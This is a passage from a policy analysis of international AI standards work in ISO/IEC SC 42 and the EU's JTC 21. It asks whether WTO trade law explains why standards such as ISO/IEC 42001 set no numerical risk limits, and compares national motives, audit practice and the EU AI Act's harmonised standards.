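American policy comes closest to the motive that the hypothesis assumes. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan criticised international bodies for promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and called for countering Chinese influence in them. The plan named the ITU but not ISO or IEC, and neither the plan nor the Commerce Department's statement relied on the TBT Agreement.

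A government that wants to limit foreign AI laws can use permissive international standards to do so. But the American complaint about vagueness is evidence against that motive, since vague text can be worse than a clear rule for a developer that fears unpredictable enforcement.

The United States has also worked to involve more countries. In the week before the Singapore plenary, ANSI held a three-day workshop there on AI standards for officials and experts from East Asia and the Pacific. The programme included an American diplomat and a State Department official who works on standards for emerging technology, according to ANSI's *Broad-Based Foundational Training Workshop on International AI Standardization* (2026). Singapore ran its own sessions for Southeast Asian governments alongside the plenary, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). Training partners'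 delegates may win a country some of their votes later, but it also helps with a real shortage of expertise, so the workshops do not prove that either government was gathering votes.

China states its aims more openly. Guidelines that its industry ministry and other agencies issued in 2024 set a target of taking part in more than 20 international AI standards by 2026. In November 2026 the market regulator said that China had led the development of 78 (People's Daily Online, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). Of these, 29 were general standards and 49 were for particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The total includes standards from outside SC 42. The regulator did not explain what counts as leading a standard, which could range from writing most of the text to supplying one of several editors.

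Sun Wei, a deputy head of department at the regulator, said China wanted its domestic and international standards to be compatible and to offer the world mature, replicable Chinese solutions (王, 2026, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*). China is also translating 78 of its national AI standards into 12 languages (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). If the international text matches the Chinese one, Chinese companies can sell abroad without redesigning their products. That is also a market access motive, but no official mentions the WTO in the Chinese reports of the press conference.

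At the same event Fan Kefeng, from the institute that does much of China's work on electronics standards, said that European bodies had adopted a Chinese-led data quality standard, ISO/IEC 5259-4, as a reference for checking compliance. 付 does not name the bodies, and JTC 21 is writing its own standard on datasets, so the claim is hard to check. It does show that Chinese officials regard it as a success when other countries' regulators use a text that China wrote.

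China also leads SC 42's guidance on risks in generative AI, which covers deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data. The regulator called it the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. Leading the drafting could benefit a government that mainly wanted to keep safety text weak or one that wanted credit for the text. The drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot check them for signs of either motive.

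### Europe and smaller countries

European delegations have the EU's AI Act to consider. JTC 21 develops several texts in parallel with SC 42, which takes the lead on some of them. One is ISO/IEC 24970, on how AI systems log events. In November 2025 JTC 21's experts were asked to work on the international ballot through their national bodies, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. If the international text meets the needs of the AI Act, Europe does not have to write another. European delegates therefore have reason to ask for more demanding clauses in SC 42, even if they are not thinking about a trade dispute.

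Singapore wants to set the method for testing generative AI. It proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming, and promoted it while hosting the plenary. Singapore has an AI safety institute and the AI Verify Foundation, so a standard close to its own methods would strengthen its position as a place to test AI. Luxembourg's agency values membership partly for early information about coming requirements. It offers local companies "privileged access" to European and international work on AI standards.

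Poorer countries face higher barriers because they have fewer specialists, and meetings are long and often far away. Even India, with a large software industry, had only one person registered in the group on functional safety in 2024. That expert had stopped responding, and the Bureau of Indian Standards noted that it needed to find others. ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed 25 countries as taking part in the parent committee's meeting in São Paulo in May 2026. Nigeria and South Africa were the only African ones, and Brazil was the only one from Latin America.

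Neither Singapore nor India cited the TBT Agreement as a reason in these documents. It would be a sensible reason for small exporting countries, since they would gain the most from a single set of rules worldwide.

### Unions, consumers and civil society

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Consumers International are liaison organisations of SC 42, so they can comment but not vote. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the European Parliament take part in working groups.

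Formal access to SC 42 has not led to much attendance. None of the contributors to the ETUC newsletter could attend its October 2025 plenary in Sydney, so they reported on it from the meeting's documents. A month later, consumer, union and small-business organisations and several non-profits attended JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen. The cost of travel explains part of this difference. Campaigners may also favour JTC 21 because a European harmonised standard affects what companies must do far more directly than an ISO text does. This may also be why Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about transparency and inclusiveness in the EU's process for AI standards rather than in SC 42's.

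Even within Europe, participation depends on national bodies. ETUC (2024) disputed these bodies' frequent claim that the system is "open and inclusive", and reported that Belgian unions had written to their economics minister. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, wants funding for unions, small firms and civil society to take part.

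COPOLCO, the consumer policy committee of ISO, wants more consumer representatives in SC 42's working groups and standards with the highest possible level of protection. But ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards work, thinks international standards should stick to technical requirements and not define fundamental rights or ethical principles. The EESC likewise wants European standards to stay out of workers' rights and collective bargaining. Both would leave these matters to legislators.

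This finding is awkward for the hypothesis, under which weak text is a loss for the people a standard is meant to protect. On rights, some of those people's representatives would prefer no text at all. They reason much like a strict government that would rather have no standard than a weak one. None of these groups mentions the WTO as a reason, although a union that feared a trade challenge to a labour law would have grounds to.

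### Three disagreements

Outsiders cannot follow most arguments in SC 42, because working documents require an account and drafts are confidential. The disagreements they can see are mostly those that affected the list of publications.

One disagreement concerns the meaning of risk. Managers tend to follow ISO 31000, a general risk management standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Product safety engineers mean the chance and severity of harm to people. An AI system that wrongly refuses loans may be a small risk to the bank and a large one to the applicants. SC 42 did not choose between the two approaches. According to Diab, it has separate projects for each and takes part in a joint ISO and IEC task force on the concept. Diab attributes the split to differences between industries, not countries, so it looks more like a dispute between professions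 than between trading partners. The result still resembles a list of options, because a government can cite whichever approach suits its law.

Another question is whether ISO/IEC 42001 is enough for the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to ETUC's December 2025 issue, European experts concluded that the international standard did not cover everything the Act requires. They could have pressed SC 42 to revise it, but instead CEN and CENELEC opened a vote on adopting it unchanged, while JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for the legal requirements. JTC 21's working group agreed on the draft unanimously in October 2025, and the standard had been published by July 2026. Europe got its stricter text without a dispute in SC 42, and the international standard did not change.

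The third is over ethics. ANEC thinks standards should leave ethical principles alone, but SC 42 has published an overview of ethical and societal concerns and is preparing guidance on addressing them. It has not set binding ethical requirements, however. That may be a compromise, or it may be because nobody knows how to turn an ethical principle into a test.

The public record does not show a government raising the TBT Agreement in any of the three cases. The outcomes still resemble what the hypothesis predicts, because the committee avoided a single demanding text each time. But different professions, different laws and an immature subject are enough to explain that.

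### The Seoul summit

The International AI Standards Summit, held in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, publicly brought together trade law and AI standards. The Korean standards agency hosted more than 300 participants from 65 countries, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). ISO, IEC and ITU issued a joint Seoul Statement at the summit on using international standards for an "inclusive, open, sustainable, fair, safe and secure future for all". Nobody would need to oppose that aim, and no legal advantage under WTO law depends on its wording.

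Jean-Marie Paugam, a deputy director-general of the WTO, told the summit that the multilateral trading system was important for trustworthy, interoperable and inclusive AI standards, according to a WTO notice (2025). This is the clearest link between the trading system and AI standards in any of these statements, but it came from the WTO, which wants its rules to matter, rather than from a delegation to SC 42.

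### What the behaviour suggests

If delegates were thinking mainly of Article 2.4, they should put the most effort into standards for physical products, where the article clearly applies. India's 2024 list shows the opposite pattern, with 17 registrations in the trustworthiness group and 16 in the group on use cases, but only one, which was inactive, in functional safety, which deals with AI in machinery and other equipment. This is weak evidence, because the list covers one country and functional safety needs rare specialists. China's 49 standards for particular uses fit a trade-law motive better, since several concern industrial equipment, but Chinese officials talk about getting other countries to adopt them, not about using them against foreign laws.

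The evidence fits other motives better. India and Singapore promote their own projects, China wants its practices adopted worldwide, Europe wants standards that suit its law, and auditors want standards they can audit against. Most of these motives broadly involve market access, because a company that meets one widely accepted standard can sell in more places. That advantage would exist without the TBT Agreement. The American government is the only participant discussed here whose stated aims include restraining other countries' AI rules.

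This conclusion rests on public statements and lists of projects and experts. A delegate who softened a clause because of a possible WTO case would have no reason to announce it, and the comments that would show it are confidential. Codex is easier to study because its meeting reports record which governments objected and why.

Certification could also weaken a standard independently of trade law. Auditors earn more from a standard that thousands of companies can meet than from one that only a few can, so they have a reason to prefer process rules that suit any organisation. Buyers must still value the certificate, which limits how easy the standard can become.

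## What the ISO/IEC AI standards require

Outsiders can't see SC 42's drafts, but they can check the finished standards for the weak wording that the hypothesis predicts. ISO's consumer policy committee calls ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, the "centerpiece" of the ISO and IEC standards on AI. It sets no thresholds and doesn't prohibit any use of AI. It does impose duties, but each organisation decides most of what they mean in practice.

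### The duties in ISO/IEC 42001

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text without changes. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services based on AI, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool follows the same clauses as the company that trained the model. A conforming organisation must:

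1. decide which of its activities the management system covers;
2. adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it;
3. set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones;
4. assess its AI risks, and assess what its systems could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse;
5. choose controls, which are measures that reduce a risk or keep it in check, and justify the choice in a "statement of applicability";
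6. have managers approve the plan and accept the risks that remain;
7. monitor the results, audit itself at planned intervals and correct failures.

A company that skips one of these steps does not conform. *Spotlight on*, a guide from Standards Australia, lists the records a company should expect to keep, including impact assessments, event logs and internal audit reports. A regulator or court could use these records after an accident, so they have some value even if the company made poor choices.

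The organisation decides nearly all the content itself. It chooses what its management system covers, so a group of companies can include one division and leave out the rest. It also sets the risk criteria. Its AI objectives must be measurable, but only "if practicable". An annex lists 38 controls, such as logging events while an AI system is in use, recording where data came from and giving outsiders a way to report harm. The organisation can leave out any control it judges unnecessary in its risk assessment, as long as it states the reason, and it can design others. About 25 pages of guidance on the controls follow, and the organisation doesn't have to explain departures from it.

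The control on testing, a typical one, requires an organisation to document how it will test a system and to set criteria for the tests. The guidance lists acceptable error rates as a possible criterion but gives no figures. For a classifier, such as software that reads X-rays, the organisation might choose a minimum F1 score, which combines the share of real cases the software finds with the share of its alarms that are right. If a system misses its criteria, the organisation should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", but it does not have to withhold the system.

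The control on incidents requires a plan for telling users about them. The law and a company's contracts determine which incidents the company must report, how quickly, and whether it must also notify any authority.

### Whose objectives count

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and an effect as a deviation, good or bad, from what the organisation expected. ISO/IEC 23894, the 2023 guidance on AI risk management, takes its definition from ISO 31000, under which the deviation is from objectives. In both standards, the objectives belong to the organisation. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company's risk assessment must identify the risks that "aid or prevent" its AI objectives.

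Suppose a company sells a chatbot, and its objectives are accurate answers, constant availability and growing sales. A user tricks the chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, and someone dies. Because the answer was accurate and the service stayed online, the death is hardly a deviation from those objectives unless publicity hurts sales. Sales above target, however, would count as an effect of uncertainty, and so as a risk with a good outcome.

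ISO/IEC 42001 partly corrects for this. When the company analyses a risk, it must consider the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, and it must take the results of its impact assessment into account. But the company decides how much weight to give them. An annex lists eleven possible objectives, including safety, fairness and privacy, and the company selects the relevant ones. The company may also define risk as product safety engineers do, to cover only harm, because a note allows each organisation to "adopt a vision of risk adapted to its context".

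ISO/IEC 23894 is less demanding because it contains guidance and no requirements. It describes the purpose of risk management as "the creation and protection of value" and leaves the governing body, usually the board, to decide how much risk the organisation will accept. Some of its advice to companies would help outsiders, such as talking to the people their systems affect, tracking how customers use the systems, and watching for effects on privacy, safety and employment. But it adds nothing specific to AI for three of the eight general principles in ISO 31000. It also warns that some other standards count only negative outcomes as risks, and that the difference "can often cause confusion".

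A safety law meant to protect bystanders needs the definition based on harm. ISO/IEC 42001 permits that definition but doesn't require it, so a legislature that copied the standard unchanged would let each company choose which definition to use.

### How two firms with different safety levels can both pass

A company seeking certification hires a certification body, because ISO and IEC do not certify anyone. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks that the certification body is competent. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), a catalogue entry for the Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, lists three accredited certifiers, BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV. In management system audits, the auditors usually review the company's documents first and then check on site that staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

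Consider two firms that sell similar chatbots and want certificates. Both test their safeguards against the same thousand attacks.

Firm A decides that it can accept a failure rate of 1 per cent, and its test finds 0.6 per cent. Firm B decides that it can accept 25 per cent, reasoning that most successful attacks produce only embarrassing text, and its test finds 20 per cent. Managers at both firms accept the remaining risk, and both firms release the chatbot. Firm B also leaves out the control that would let outsiders report harm, and notes that its customer service line already serves that purpose.

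Both firms can pass because each has set criteria, assessed its risks, justified its controls, obtained approval and kept records. An auditor who thought Firm B reckless could ask how it arrived at 25 per cent, and could record a failure to conform if the firm had ignored foreseeable misuse or if its assessment couldn't produce the "consistent, valid and comparable results" that the standard requires. But no clause lets the auditor replace the firm's figure with a lower one.

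Firm A might even have the harder audit. If its next version fails against 1.4 per cent of the attacks, it misses its own limit and must either fix the problem or document why it is releasing the chatbot anyway. Firm B, at 20 per cent, has nothing to explain. A firm that wants an easy audit therefore has a reason to set a loose limit.

A certificate still shows that somebody in the firm is responsible for AI risk and that the firm has tested the system and kept the results. A buyer could also ask to see the criteria. Buyers who treat the certificate as a measure of safety, or do not check which division it covers, will overestimate what it shows.

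In a trade dispute, a foreign government could compare a company's freedom to set its own limit under ISO/IEC 42001 to the "X sardines" clause and argue that a national limit of 1 per cent forbids what the international standard allows. The argument looks weak, because the standard requires a company's AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and it lists legal prohibitions among the things a company may have to take into account. A company that faces a 1 per cent limit can adopt it as its own criterion and comply with both the law and the standard. The standard is therefore closer to a documented process than to an express permission. It is undemanding, as the hypothesis predicts, but it offers little help to a government challenging a strict AI law under Article 2.4.

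### Vocabulary, testing, functional safety and control

ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard, places no requirements on companies, but ISO/IEC 42001 depends on its terms. It defines an AI system as one that people have built to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The OECD and the EU's AI Act refer instead to "explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD's wording more easily covers a system that has picked up goals nobody intended, which is one of safety researchers' concerns. The difference may have little effect, since people choose the training objective of every such system. But a definition determines which systems a law covers, so the phrase could matter more in a dispute than a vague duty would.

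SC 42's other safety documents are mostly technical reports and specifications, and many were unfinished in mid-2026. The table combines ISO's June 2026 project list with publication dates from *ART/1*, BSI's page for the British committee that follows SC 42's work.

| Subject | Document | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | Report TR 5469 | Published January 2024 |
| Functional safety | Specification TS 22440, in three parts | Committee drafts |
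| Controllability | Specification TS 8200 | Published April 2024 |
| Overview of AI testing | Specification TS 42119-2 | Published November 2025 |
| Verification and validation | Specification TS 42119-3 | Approval stage |
| Red teaming | Specification TS 42119-7 | New project |
| Testing of text-generating systems | Specification TS 42119-8 | New project |
| Human oversight | Guidance, ISO/IEC 42105 | Approval stage |
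| Risks in generative AI | Guidance, TS 25568 | Committee draft |
| Data for incident reports | ISO/IEC 25870 | New project |

The document on human oversight may have been published since then. Those on red teaming and incident reports almost certainly have not, because neither had a committee draft in June.

Functional safety concerns the parts of a machine that must work to prevent an accident, such as the sensor that stops a press when a hand is in the way. TR 5469 discusses the use of AI in such parts, but as a technical report it can't contain requirements. TS 22440 is meant to supply them, and its first part is titled "Requirements". Of the documents on SC 42's list, it is the most likely to set demanding safety requirements.

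ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) sets out a basic framework of principles, characteristics and approaches for keeping an automated system under control. It covers whether an operator can observe the system's state, how the system moves between states, how control passes between parties, and what resources the transfer takes. These topics are useful for designers to consider, but according to its scope, the document offers approaches to improving control. That is much weaker than requiring, for example, that an operator be able to stop a system within two seconds.

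The testing documents follow the same pattern. SC 42 has published one, which gives an overview, and the two that deal most directly with chatbots were still at the start of the process. In 2026, companies had no international standard to follow for red teaming.

### What frontier developers and evaluators ask for

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, ask more specific questions about these models, as do the government institutes that evaluate them. Many of the questions concern dangerous capabilities. Scholefield and colleagues' list of these includes attacking computer systems, deceiving and manipulating people, acquiring weapons, developing AI, and "self-proliferation", in which a model spreads copies of itself. By early 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had reported testing for some of these capabilities and referred to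 them in their risk management policies.

ISO/IEC 42001 names few of these dangers. Its guidance mentions deepfakes, election interference and model theft, and a company that took "foreseeable misuse" seriously would also have to consider weapons and cyberattacks. But no clause requires testing for any particular capability.

None of the titles on SC 42's project list in June 2026 mentions frontier or general-purpose models, or dangerous capabilities. The closest are projects on red teaming, risks in generative AI and incident data, and a draft framework for describing the methods and capabilities of AI systems. The red-teaming text could still cover dangerous capabilities, but a new project has three years to reach the approval stage, and frontier models will have changed a great deal by then.

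Thresholds show a similar gap. A frontier developer's policy typically requires stronger safeguards before release if tests show that a model has a certain capability. Many proposals for international agreements go further and would let test results determine whether a company may continue to develop or deploy the model at all. Governments have also based thresholds on the computation used in training, because it is easy to measure. The EU's AI Act places general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in its "systemic risk" category. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025 (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*).

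The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the authorities. SC 42's project, judging by its title, will standardise the data in incident reports. That would help regulators compare incidents across countries, but the duty to report would still have to come from a law.

Frontier policies share one weakness with ISO/IEC 42001, since each developer writes its own limits and can make them loose or change them. But a frontier policy names the danger and usually publishes the limit, so outsiders can compare companies and notice when a limit changes. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company may keep its risk criteria private. A developer could use its frontier policy as the risk criteria for its ISO/IEC 42001 management system, and an auditor could then check whether it had followed the policy.

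### Other reasons for general text

The published standards contain much of the vagueness that the hypothesis predicts, but at least four other explanations, none of which depends on trade law, also predict it.

**Immature measurement** is the most obvious obstacle to setting numerical thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues describe AI evaluation as a young science in which a small change to a prompt can significantly alter the result. They also report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect. A model that passes may not be dangerous, however, since answering questions about biology is different from helping a novice build a weapon. Righetti suggests working backwards from a test that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help. Until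 evaluators have tests like that, a committee has no reliable measure on which to base a threshold.

This explains the lack of thresholds for chatbots better than the lack of thresholds for classifiers, which engineers have measured for decades. SC 42 published a specification on measuring classification in 2022, but ISO/IEC 42001 still leaves each organisation to choose the score, probably because the right score depends on the use. A miss rate that is acceptable in a spam filter would be far too high in a cancer scanner. Diab presents SC 42's documents as "horizontal" texts on which others build standards for particular fields. If this explanation is right, numerical thresholds should appear in the standards for those fields. SC 42's registered project on unwanted bias in healthcare AI will be an early test.

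Much of ISO/IEC 42001 comes from the template for ISO's management-system standards, which share clause numbers, titles and core text so that a company can run several together. The shared text is why ISO/IEC 42001 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. ISO 9001, the quality management standard, dates from 1987, eight years before the TBT Agreement took effect, and like ISO/IEC 42001 it left companies to set their own objectives. Trade law therefore did not create the format, although it might have influenced SC 42's decision to start with a management system rather than a product standard.

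Commercial motives that would exist without the WTO, including industry preference, would also produce a text that any organisation can adopt. ISO/IEC (2023), on the page where IEC sells ISO/IEC 42001, lists "cost savings and efficiency gains" among the standard's benefits. Auditors have an interest in a text that thousands of companies can meet, and a general text also sells more copies.

**The need to fit many legal systems** is the explanation closest to trade law for why the standards don't fix an acceptable level of risk. India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without deviations. CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 23894 without modification in February 2024 (BSI, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management*, 2024). The standards bodies of 34 countries then had until August to withdraw any conflicting national standards. Countries would probably not have adopted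 the texts so easily if they had fixed an acceptable level of risk. Some consumer representatives support this restraint. ISO's consumer policy committee recommends that standards writers "defer to" existing legislation and build on it, although it also wants the highest possible protection. Faveri and colleagues, whose work Google.org funded, want countries to write the same standards into their laws, partly to make trade easier. That would be simpler with general texts than with strict ones.

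ISO and IEC committees can agree on numbers when the subject allows it. ISO's pottery standard limits how much lead and cadmium may leach into food. IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, grades safety functions by their probability of dangerous failure. At the highest level, the chance of such a failure must be below one in 100 million per hour of operation. The IEC published the standard in the years after the TBT Agreement took effect, so the agreement's preference for international standards did not prevent a precise text. The precedent is limited because engineers had long records of how relays and valves fail, and users of IEC 61508 must still work out which level a machine needs. But those users choose from levels with fixed meanings, whereas Firm A and Firm B each invent their own.

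### Process rules and a fast-moving technology

People usually defend the lack of numerical limits in ISO/IEC 42001 by saying that such limits would quickly go out of date. IEC makes this point on its sales page, which recommends the standard for a "rapidly changing field". SC 42's own record supports the argument. Its vocabulary standard came out in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and by June 2026 an amendment to cover generative AI had only finished its enquiry vote. A failure rate set in 2022 would have applied to attacks that nobody uses any more. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who think governments should revise computation thresholds as often as every couple of months, which is faster than any ISO committee can work. A rule that tells companies to set criteria, test against them and review the results can stay the same while the tests change.

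This is a good argument against fixed numbers, but it doesn't justify everything that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open. Some process rules would age slowly. A standard could require a company to have an outside body test its riskiest systems, publish its limits, delay a release when a system misses them, or tell an authority about serious accidents. None of these rules needs a number or settled measurement science, and ISO/IEC 42001 makes none of them compulsory. Differences between national laws could explain why the standard leaves accident reports to governments, and the cost to companies could explain the other omissions. Trade law may also be a cause, since governments might dispute a rule on outside testing at the WTO.

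### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The best evidence would be the comments that national bodies submit with their votes. An objection that another government might cite a clause in a trade dispute would directly support the hypothesis, while comments about costs, audits and conflicts with domestic law would make trade law look unimportant. Some cases would be ambiguous, because a delegation protecting its own law would object in the same way whether it feared a WTO complaint or only confusion among its companies.

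SC 42's standards can be compared with the testing methods of the government AI institutes without access to confidential papers. Trade law gives those methods no preference while the institutes' network stays closed. If the institutes agree on specific pass marks while SC 42, working on the same subject at the same time, agrees only on general advice, immature measurement can't be the reason. The difference could still come from consensus rules or industry influence, so the comparison can weaken the measurement explanation but can't prove either of these.

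Comparing two SC 42 documents would better show whether trade law or immature measurement weakens the standards. Article 2.4 clearly applies to AI in machinery but barely applies to online chatbots. If the legal weight given to international standards weakens them, TS 22440 on functional safety should end up vaguer than TS 42119-7 on red teaming. If immature measurement is the cause, TS 42119-7 should be vaguer, because engineers know much more about how machines fail than about how chatbots do. Both documents should be available within about three years, unless SC 42 abandons one.

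## Why Europe is writing its own AI standards

The European Union had more reason than most governments to base its AI rules on SC 42's standards. China had already questioned the AI Act in the TBT Committee, and because both belong to the interim appeal arrangement, China could pursue a complaint to a binding ruling. The EU had also long argued that international standards should come from bodies made up of national delegations, such as ISO and IEC. If trade law's preference for international standards can keep a strict regulator from departing from them, it should have done so with the EU.

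The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for European standards on ten subjects. Their joint committee, JTC 21, has adopted several ISO/IEC documents unchanged, but it is writing most of the standards that companies will use to comply with the EU AI Act.

### The presumption of conformity

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or an AI safety component in a lift. Articles 9 to 15 set general requirements for risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The EU relies on harmonised standards for the detail.

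Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the Act's requirements, but only those that the standard covers. The presumption starts when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act.

Providers may use methods other than the harmonised standards. The October 2025 draft of JTC 21's quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a fall detector manufacturer that relies on its own technical solution after a thorough risk assessment. The manufacturer would have to convince regulators that its solution is good enough. The choice matters more for biometric systems, because a provider that applies the harmonised standards can assess its own system, while one that doesn't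 must pay an outside body to assess it.

The TBT Agreement's legal premium depends mostly on which body approved a standard, so a weak text can have it. But a harmonised standard earns this presumption only after the Commission reviews its content and cites it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. ETUC reported that in 2025 the Commission listed improvements JTC 21's working draft on cybersecurity needed before it could qualify, and that the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. No public authority can send an SC 42 text back in this way.

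If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text, Article 41 lets the Commission write *common specifications* itself, provided it has not already cited a harmonised standard on the subject. Systems that follow these specifications are presumed to meet the requirements they cover, as they would be under a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is equivalent.

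### What the Commission asked for

The Commission first requested standards in May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal, and replaced that request in June 2025 to match the final law. The new version, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025), lets CEN and CENELEC base harmonised standards on ISO or IEC texts, but they should not do so "unless compatibility with the purpose and approach" of the Act can be ensured.

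Under Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement, a government must use the relevant international standard unless it has a reason not to, while the Commission told its standards bodies to use one only if it fits. But the Commission's request also requires the drafters to take international work into account "to the extent appropriate" and to base their terminology on international terms as far as possible. Their standards must also be consistent with the EU's "international obligations", which would include the TBT Agreement, though the request doesn't name it.

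The Commission could have demanded numerical limits on risk, but it asked mainly for methods instead. On accuracy, for example, it wanted standards that make providers choose suitable measures, declare the results and check them reliably, with specific metrics for certain kinds of system "where justified".

### Where the ISO/IEC texts fall short

The Commission's case against relying on SC 42 comes largely from its science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC). The JRC's early *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* found that international standards already covered part of the Act's requirements and that JTC 21 planned European standards for many of the gaps. The JRC's 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, described the mismatch between international standards and the Act's requirements more fully.

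Its main objection is that the international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. For example, ISO 31000 allows an organisation to deal with a risk by sharing it, such as through insurance. A bank whose software wrongly refuses loans could reduce its own risk by insuring itself against lawsuits, but the applicants would still have no loan.

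The JRC also objects that the ISO/IEC work focuses on organisations, whereas the Act regulates systems and products. Documents that contain only guidance, such as ISO/IEC 23894, cannot support a presumption of conformity because they set no requirements. Existing international standards did not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI.

The JRC still thought that parts of ISO/IEC 42001 could be useful and that SC 42's classification of transparency information, since published as ISO/IEC 12792, could be a solid foundation. The JRC is part of the European Commission, whose law it was defending, but the brief's main factual claims about the ISO/IEC texts are accurate. The JRC's objection to organisation-centred standards is harder to apply consistently, because JTC 21's own quality management standard also sets requirements for how a company runs its processes.

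### The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements

The Vienna Agreement of 1991, between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, between IEC and CENELEC, already let the European bodies use SC 42's work. CEN and CENELEC can adopt a finished international text or develop one jointly with ISO or IEC, with one side leading the drafting and both voting in parallel. Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, summed up the Vienna Agreement in 2024 as "international first".

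These are agreements between standards bodies, and they let a European committee decide that an international text does not suit its purpose. JTC 21 did so in 2024. It declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). For other subjects it took the international text, as a list in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) and later newsletters show:

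| Subject | ISO/IEC text | What JTC 21 did with it | JTC 21's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and machine-learning framework | 22989, 23053 | Adopted | None |
| Quality model for AI software | 25059 | Adopted | None |
| Bias | TR 24027, TS 12791 | Adopted | In preparation |
| Risk management | 23894 | Adopted | prEN 18228 |
| Management system | 42001 | Put to a vote on adoption | EN 18286 |
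| Logging | 24970 | Develops it with SC 42, which leads | prEN 18229-1 |
| Cybersecurity | None adopted | – | prEN 18282 |

The international documents JTC 21 adopted mostly define terms or give advice. Where a company has to prove that it complies with the Act, the committee usually wrote its own text, even if it had already adopted an international standard on the same subject. ISO/IEC 23894 is now also a European standard, but following it gives a European company no presumption of conformity.

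The new texts still borrow much from ISO. The draft of EN 18286 takes its machine-learning terms from ISO/IEC 22989 and much of its management vocabulary from ISO's shared template, but it replaces SC 42's definition of an AI system with the one in the AI Act. It also defines "quality" as compliance with the Act, whereas ISO 9001 includes what customers expect.

An annex to EN 18286 maps its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to that standard can see what it still has to add. The company needs a strategy for complying with the law, including the conformity assessment. BSI (2026) found nothing on this in ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001. The company also has to meet additional clauses on monitoring a system after sale and reporting serious incidents.

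### One requirement side by side

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to decide which risks it will accept. So does *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, prEN 18228, May 2026), a draft that may still change.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Risks to the company's AI objectives, taking account of effects on people | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
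| Risks to the company itself | Included | Excluded |
| Who sets the limit of acceptable risk | The company | The company, using objective criteria |
| Fixed limit | None | None |

If Firm B, the imaginary chatbot company that accepts a 25 per cent failure rate, sold a high-risk system for assessing benefit claims, it could still pass its ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Under the European draft, it would have to judge the probability and severity of harm to claimants and take account of what good practice in the industry can achieve. If its competitors kept failures below 1 per cent, Firm B's figure would be difficult to defend. But the draft's scope states that it "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so an auditor still could not cite a numerical limit that Firm B had exceeded.

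JTC 21 doesn't need the agreement of the American or Chinese national body, and trade law doesn't give its own texts the preference it gives international standards. Yet JTC 21 also left the limit to the company. This is some of the best evidence against trade law as the reason for the missing limits. Immature measurement and the wide range of systems that both standards cover explain them better.

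The comparison has a weakness, because JTC 21 also seeks consensus and its standards have legal consequences. The presumption of conformity could give companies the same motive to weaken a European text as the TBT Agreement is supposed to give them in SC 42. But the Commission never asked JTC 21 for fixed limits, so the committee did not have to remove them to reach consensus.

### Deadlines and delays

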